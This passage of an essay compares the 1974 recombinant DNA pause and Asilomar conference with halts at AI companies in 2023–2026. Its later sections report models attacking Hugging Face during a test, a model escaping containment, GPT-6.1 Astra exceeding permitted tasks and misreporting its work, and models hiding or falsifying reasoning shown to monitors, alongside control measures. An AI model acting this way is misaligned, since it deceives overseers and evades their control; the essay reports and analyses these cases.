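Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, went ahead with experiments on plasmids that contained no tumour genes. By March 1973 they had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and the combined plasmid multiplied in *E. coli*. Boyer described the result in June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA.

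Two researchers from Cambridge in England asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour the next morning. The participants who were still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and voted to publish their request, which appeared in *Science* in September. Donald Fredrickson tells this story in detail in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). In 1975 he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

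The Academy turned to Berg, who invited six other scientists to a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. They included Watson, Norton Zinder and the virologist David Baltimore. Berg recalled Zinder saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. By then Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had put frog DNA into bacteria, so the technique evidently worked with animal genes too.

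Cohen had asked to join this small group, but Berg had reportedly told him that it would consist of cancer researchers. When Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended its meeting, he worried that the group would restrict his field more than others and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the group's letter, and later invited Boyer and two more Stanford scientists to sign. The appeal now had eleven signatures, including those of Cohen and Boyer, who were furthest ahead with the technique. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, insisted that the appeal not look like a private letter, so the group became an official committee of the Academy.

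Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when their strains did not already have these traits. It also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
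- Type 2 would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as Cohen, Boyer and Morrow had done with the frog genes, because many animal cells contain DNA resembling that of tumour viruses. They did not ask anyone to stop these experiments. They also asked the director of NIH to consider an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

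The halt was a pause, meant to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would suffer. Berg's group stopped in order to get the evidence, whereas the committee that votes to continue in *AI 2027* wants stronger evidence before it will stop. Berg's group lost little by stopping, because it was giving up a few experiments for some months and could carry on with the rest of its research.

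### How widely scientists observed the pause

Twenty years later, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the pause had been "universally observed". Both had helped organise the conference that followed, so they were not neutral witnesses, and nobody had inspected any laboratories to check compliance.

Some evidence supports it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop type 1 experiments he was already doing. In France, the government's research agency imposed similar limits when it reviewed grants in the summer of 1974. The British Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how its scientists should respond.

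Scientists also had little to gain by cheating. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it to get any credit, and publication would have revealed the breach. The wish to publish first, which had helped ruin Szilard's plan in 1939, made violations easier to detect in 1974. This would not have worked against laboratories that did not intend to publish, such as those in the secret biological weapons program the Soviet Union was then expanding.

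### The meeting in February 1975

*Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* lists 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Berg, Baltimore and the other organizers had invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, along with experts on its possible hazards. Five Soviet scientists attended. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

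Neither Pollack nor Mertz is on Fredrickson's list of participants. The organisers briefly considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist whose course had introduced Mertz to the social questions around genetic engineering. He wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. When Baltimore opened the meeting, he took weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. He also warned that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

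Working groups had prepared proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The plasmid group wanted detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that politicians would turn the group's recommendations into law. Watson, who had signed the letter in July, now called for ending the pause without such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

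The virus group wrote two pages, in which all but one member recommended that most work proceed under existing rules for tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis of NIH wrote a dissent, arguing that researchers should also wait until they had safer carriers for the genes. A day later the whole group accepted the need for weakened organisms. Lewis had long been cautious about his own hybrid viruses, and in 1971 had hesitated to send samples to Watson's laboratory without an agreement on precautions.

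The idea of biological containment did the most to make agreement possible. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on designing bacteria, viruses and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Several participants worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning. Participants no longer had to choose between stopping the research and trusting everyone never to spill anything.

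On the third evening Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, chaired a session on the law. Alexander Capron, a law professor, told the scientists that the public would insist on a say through government. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained how injured people might sue them for negligence, or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He added that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their laboratories, because employers have a legal duty to protect their workers. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the rest of the night drafting a statement for the final morning.

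### Matching precautions to risk

The scheme they proposed required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the final version, which the table below simplifies:

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
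| Low | Restricted access, no sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened organisms | Putting animal virus genes or mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms | Making an especially virulent germ resistant to more antibiotics |
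| Too high for now | None thought adequate | Cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs |

The last category also included growing more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products. The pause therefore ended for most experiments but continued for a few. The experiment that had alarmed Pollack fell under moderate risk, so researchers could do it once they had suitable bacteria.

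These levels were educated guesses that the people who set them expected to revise. The participants argued over them until the last hour, and some were dismayed that cloning random pieces of mammal DNA would require facilities that few universities had.

On the final morning Berg wanted to proceed without formal votes, but Brenner proposed testing support for one proposition: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority agreed. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Two others later recalled voting no as well.

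The nearly unanimous vote is a little misleading. Anderson, one of the sharpest critics, voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and felt he could not reject the proposals outright. Watson and Lederberg thought the proposals too restrictive. Most of the people who wanted a longer pause were absent. The group Science for the People had sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a part in the decision, but the participants never formally discussed it.

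### Federal guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

An NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement the next day as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. Full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. For EK2, researchers had to weaken *E. coli* so much that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture can contain about a billion bacteria, so spilling one millilitre would leave roughly ten alive, and spilling ten litres would leave about 100,000. Weakening the bacteria therefore reduced the danger of an accident, but laboratories still had to be careful and limit the volumes they used.

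NIH could withhold money from scientists who broke the rules, a power Berg's committee had lacked. Private companies with no federal money did not have to follow the rules. Several members of Congress and state legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine.

Cities could still set their own limits. On the evening that officials announced the federal guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. The city then set up a review board of residents, which met twice a week through the autumn to hear scientists explain their work and argue about its safety. If the board could not agree on rules that the council would accept, the city might ban the research. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that allowed the work but added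 two requirements to the federal rules, a local biohazards committee and regular inspections.

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue in Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025) that the agreement helped Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology by giving researchers clear rules and earning public trust. Harvard and MIT were probably the larger reason, but the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away. After Vellucci's hearing, nonscientists who could have stopped the research chose to allow it, with more safeguards than the experts had asked for. This is a counterexample to the common fear that outsiders will block research if they are given a say.

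The federal rules remained strict until the end of 1978. By then, a 1977 conference at Falmouth had concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Researchers had also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that cells must edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so they could not make proteins from most natural animal genes, as scientists had feared they might. Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated by 1995.

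### Rivalry for credit and money

The participants competed hard. Berg was upset when Morrow's work with Cohen and Boyer deprived his own group of priority in gene cloning. Cohen had tried to keep the first results quiet until publication, and had threatened to write a separate letter when he thought Berg's might harm his field. But a laboratory that fell behind would lose credit and perhaps a prize, whereas the officials who argued about the hydrogen bomb thought falling behind might lose them a war. The sources contain no sign that participants feared a foreign government would use the pause to get ahead. A. A. Bayev, who spoke for the Soviet delegation, endorsed the consensus, and by Fredrickson's account his remarks gave a wistful impression that Soviet molecular biology was lagging.

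Commercial interests were beginning to matter. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria with animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who handled Stanford's patents, saw the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Cohen submitted the details in June, a month before the Berg letter appeared, and Stanford filed the application in November, in the middle of the pause.

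The application covered work that Cohen and Boyer had already done, so it did not breach the pause. But the two had helped their universities seek rights over the technique while they were asking others to wait. Morrow and Robert Helling, another co-author, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Stanford officials discussed how it looked to file a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow", and Berg worried that publicity would distract from safety. Cohen said he would not profit personally. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application, and Yi records that Cohen refused to discuss it when Helling asked him there.

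Commercial pressure increased after the meeting. Boyer co-founded Genentech, an early biotechnology company, in April 1976, and several groups began racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 a researcher in San Francisco used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake in February but kept working with the bacteria for a while before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

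Genentech legally avoided the heaviest restrictions in the NIH guidelines by building genes from chemicals instead of taking them from animals. NIH had written the guidelines to deal with unknown pieces of natural DNA, so those restrictions did not cover artificial genes. The company had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978. This alternative gave Genentech less reason to fight or break the rules. The breach in San Francisco suggests that the 1974 pause might have been harder to keep three years later, when companies had money at stake.

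### The criticisms and the replies

Many critics objected that scientists were judging the risks of their own work. Curtiss, who had supported the pause, warned NIH in 1976 that researchers who helped write the guidelines might seem to have a stake in them. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky thought the organisers should have consulted more experts on infectious disease, as well as environmental groups and people who worked on workplace safety. He admitted that a wider meeting might have lost control of the issues. Berg and Singer replied that the public debate had been valuable, and that scientists had avoided restrictive national laws by acting early and openly.

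Scientists had to start the pause, because in 1973 hardly anyone else understood the technique well enough to worry about it. But they had less claim to decide alone on what terms it should end, since people living near their laboratories would bear part of the risk. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that self-regulation was only a small part of a process that soon involved mayors, residents and federal officials. That is fair for 1976 and 1977, but scientists acted largely on their own during the seven months of the pause.

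Berg and Singer answered that they had left ethics out deliberately, because they had only a few days and the genetic engineering of plants, animals and people was still too speculative to discuss usefully. That is a reasonable explanation for omitting human genetic engineering, but they did not explain why they omitted weapons. Germ weapons already existed, and the type 1 experiments, which could produce toxin-making or antibiotic-resistant bacteria, were an obvious concern. Discussing weapons might have divided the meeting and would not have exposed the Soviet program. But because the participants left weapons out, their safety rules dealt only with accidents.

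Most scientists now think the participants overestimated the danger. Anderson called them "a bunch of innocents abroad" a few months after the meeting, because so few had handled dangerous germs. Berg and Singer conceded in 1995 that those who had seen no risk turned out to be right, since millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. Scientists did many of the early experiments under strict precautions, which may have prevented some accidents, but the later unregulated experiments are good evidence that ordinary recombinant DNA work is safe.

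Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge the meeting by what scientists learned afterwards. In 1974 they had almost no data on how the new bacteria would behave, and finding out was worth a few months' delay. The rules that followed were a greater burden and took almost four years to relax. Berg was less sure about his decision once the political fight was under way. According to the magazine *Distillations*, when he was asked on television in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out, he answered that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

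The fiftieth anniversary in 2025 drew more attention to what the scientists had left out. In an article published that February, Yi gives commerce and the two graduate students a larger role in the story, and doubts Stanford's claim that it could use its patent to enforce safety. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in their chapter for a series of meetings on AI and science, use the Cambridge hearings to argue that AI needs continuing democratic oversight. Both accounts weaken the popular version, in which a few responsible scientists recognised a danger and settled the matter among themselves, but neither shows that the 1974 pause failed.

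### The appeal against mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to exercise similar restraint over mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

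In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about these dangers, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that the international scientific community has since taken up the question. The synthetic biologist John Glass says in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that pretty much everyone agrees nobody should create mirror life. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict the research. In October 2026, Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* still reported calls not to make mirror bacteria. Mirror organisms remained hypothetical in mid-November, when *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect them.

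The appeal has held so far, but nobody has yet been able to break it. Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have done within weeks, while today's biologists are giving up work that is probably years away. That makes it easier for them to agree, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence of what they will do once someone can build the organism.

Scientists trying to prevent mirror life also face a harder version of the problem that Berg's committee solved by naming two types of experiment to pause. Individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines, but some of the same research could bring a whole mirror bacterium closer, so scientists have to decide where to stop. Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving more difficult than the wide agreement against it would suggest. The 1974 pause was also easier to end, because researchers could resume once weakened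 bacteria and better laboratories were available. If mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the warning suggests, scientists may never trust any level of containment, and they would then have to give up making them permanently.

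## Decisions to stop inside AI companies, 2023–2026

Berg's committee could only ask other biologists to stop, whereas a few directors and officers at an AI company can order a stop, at least formally. The best-known use of a board's power came in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman but failed to keep him out. They were not trying to stop a model. In 2026, however, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic held models back because of what the models could do or had done in tests.

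### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company. Its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone else.

The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

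Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed the letter too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board, and the other three directors who had voted against Altman left.

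Altman's removal from OpenAI was a dispute over leadership and candour, and only indirectly tested whether a few people could halt AI development. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for about two days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, but the board members who voted to remove Altman have given compatible accounts. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

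In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written the outside directors a 52-page memorandum accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another, and that he had been thinking about the dismissal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who later signed the staff letter. These complaints were relevant to safety because directors can't oversee it if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. But none of the four has said that they were trying to stop a training run or withhold a model.

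The episode shows indirectly how a board can lose after using its power. Nobody seriously disputed that the four directors had the votes and the authority to remove Altman. They lost because Microsoft was ready to hire the whole company, so the work could have continued without them. According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. A board that ordered a halt might face the same threat and have to give the same answer. It might also do better, since the 2023 directors had explained almost nothing to the staff they needed, and a documented danger would have given some employees a reason to stay.

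### The people who can stop a model now

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 that included Altman. He left that September, when it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee, which had four members in 2025, reviews the safety of major models and can delay a release until the company addresses its concerns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware included this power in the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever stopped a release.

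Day-to-day decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, belong to the chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The 2025 version also allows the company to adjust its requirements, including by loosening them, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, with places for five trustees who own no shares in the company. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model meets the company's safety policy. The trust cannot stop a model directly, but it elects directors, eventually a majority of the board, and the board can replace the chief executive. This process is slow for a decision that may have to be made within days. The trust's publicly known decisions have been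 appointments.

That policy once committed Anthropic to pausing training if it could not make a more dangerous model safe. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenBrain's leaders make nearly the same argument in *AI 2027*. Anthropic accepted it as a general rule, before it had to decide whether to pause over any particular model.

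In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Several senior people would review the documents, and each could veto the run. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

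Individual vetoes make a stop much more likely than a majority vote does. If each of three officers has an independent 20 per cent chance of objecting to a run, at least two will object about 10 per cent of the time, and at least one about 49 per cent. In practice the difference would be smaller, because the officers would see the same evidence and talk to one another. They also work for a chief executive who can replace them. Still, four committee members in *AI 2027* oppose continuing in the ending where everyone dies, and a veto from any one of them would have been enough to stop the work.

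OpenAI described these as early guidelines and said it had begun to apply them. They matter because most of the older powers concern release, and a company can stop other things too.

### Mythos Preview and the two-month restriction

A company can refuse to release a model, refuse to use it internally, or refuse to train it further. Withholding a model from the public protects against criminals and careless customers but does little about a misaligned AI, which could still sabotage research inside the company or escape from its computers. Only a limit on internal use or training addresses that danger, and it is a bigger sacrifice for the company because AI now does much of the work of building the next model.

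Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview applied almost entirely to its release. When the company announced the model in April 2026, it said Mythos was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before others had similar tools. An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less conclusive evidence that the model was much better at finding them in practice.

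Anthropic's own staff kept using Mythos Preview. The company's safety report on the model describes a 24-hour review before an early version went into wide internal use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that company researchers had used the model to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One was HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Finding that attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. None of this broke the restriction, which had never covered Anthropic's own research.

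On 9 June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some risky requests to a weaker model. The restriction was therefore a short pause. Anthropic ended it when, by its own judgment, it had a way to release the capability more safely, much as biologists resumed work once they had weakened bacteria.

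### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI went further in August by stopping some training. In July, its models had carried out a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Early evidence also suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as background to the decision.

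OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. By the time it announced this on 18 August, it had restarted some of the work, but its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied smaller ones. The details come from 刘 (2026), *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. Altman said that a new model would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. It estimated that this would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work, which means that a fixed amount of computing power would support about a sixth less of that work.

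OpenAI paused while it was losing ground commercially. Its revenue had grown by 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion in revenue for the same period. The pause is therefore better evidence of restraint than one by a company with nothing to lose. As 刘 reported, some readers of the announcement pointed out that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met its own safety conditions, and that it is hard to distinguish a pause for safety from an excuse for a disappointing training run. OpenAI promised a technical report, but this could only partly solve the problem of verification.

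In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had caused some of the concern. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had reported that trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities first. The August stop affected the training of future models much more than this release.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) linked the second pause to an incident on 20 September involving an internal research model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported in November that the company had extended monitoring to all internal uses in which models had access to tools, because it had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI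 also said it could now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two kinds of test. Kanchwala describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within the tasks it had permission to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

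These results were more specific than the anomalies in the memo about Agent-4. OpenAI could compare two models on the same tests and see that the new one was worse. It also had little immediate need for the new model, because it had just released GPT-6 Astra and two companion models, Sol and Luna, which could partly substitute for it. But cancelling it still meant giving up the major improvement in working without human help that the company had expected, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Work without human help is also where exceeding instructions does the most damage.

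Jain's explanation covered only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It left open whether OpenAI's staff could keep using the model or its developers could build on it. The training pause in late September was a separate decision. In mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). OpenAI had permanently dropped one version of its model and delayed an improved product by a month or two.

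| Decision | Public release | Use inside the company | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations only; a similar model followed in June | Continued | The restriction did not cover it |
| OpenAI's first training pause, August | GPT-6 Astra still came out in September | Smaller evaluations continued | Some runs stopped for two weeks, the largest for longer |
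| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Unknown | OpenAI paused its most powerful models separately that month |

Companies considered their rivals when making these decisions. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with other leading companies, though he thought agreement might be difficult. In late November the company proposed limits on how far future systems could exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before they passed each limit. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI thought that a company holding back alone could lose ground, and described its own pause as costly for this reason. The proposal did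 not specify where the first limit should be or how a company would show that it was ready to pass it.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models are safe to release

By November the companies had models much more powerful than anything they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The interviewees said many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning, or wrote down a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

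These accounts are anonymous and do not show what share of the staff agrees. They do show that people with access to the systems were discussing all three kinds of stop. One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. That would protect the public from misuse, but the most capable systems would still be used where they could speed up AI research the most, and fewer outsiders could examine them. The committee in *AI 2027* also votes on internal use, not public release.

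An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar objection, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Several employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

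In 2023 OpenAI's employees showed that they could overrule their board by threatening to leave. In principle they could use the same threat to force a halt, and it would be powerful because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it worked in 2023 because nearly all of them joined within days, Microsoft offered them jobs, and their shares were worth more with Altman back. Employees who wanted a halt would have to agree on what to stop, and many would be acting against their own financial interest.

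### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the most recent case, the request to pause came from the US government rather than from a company's safety team. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break this encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that this alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal.

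The *New York Times* reported the NSA's request to OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency wanted both companies to stop their cryptography research and leave anything further to a small team that worked closely with it, so somebody would still have continued the research. Liberal TR Haber's *US Spy Agency Pressed Big AI Labs to Pause Cryptography Probing* (2026) reported that the companies complied, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did.

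The companies' joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, fits the second account better. The two companies confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they argued that this kind of testing gives defenders time.

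The halt covered publication and some uses of the models but not research, which is roughly the division Szilard wanted for uranium in 1939. It had one advantage over his plan, because only a few companies had the models that made the discoveries. It also had an old weakness, because when the government and the companies announced that the flaws existed, they told rivals it was worth looking for them.

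They had little choice, since other organisations had to replace the vulnerable systems. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, a joint notice from the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The difference may be only that a flaw can be serious without being easy to exploit yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cyber security agency, which the NSA had briefed, agreed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat.

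VandeHei also claims more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He does not name the models. If he is right, officials whose decisions are secret now hold some of the most effective power to stop a release, and outsiders cannot tell from a company's announcement who decided to wait.

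The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued against slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure and cooperation with security agencies, especially when defenders need time to repair their systems. But she distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less research would give everyone less reason to trust it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making them. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her argument in their statement,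 also have an interest in it.

Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports Goldwasser's argument because it suggests that others with similar models could find them too. But those two companies have some of the best models, and a rival might need months to catch up. A pause could be useful even if it only delayed the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer, so a few months could decide whether they finish before an attacker has a working method. Delaying the discovery would also delay the point at which someone could steal it. However, defenders would know less about which systems to replace first, and an adversary who has already recorded encrypted messages can wait to read them. Goldwasser's argument is strong against an open-ended halt by American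 companies alone, but much weaker against a pause of a few months on the most dangerous work while everyone else replaces the old systems.

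## Why some halts held and others did not

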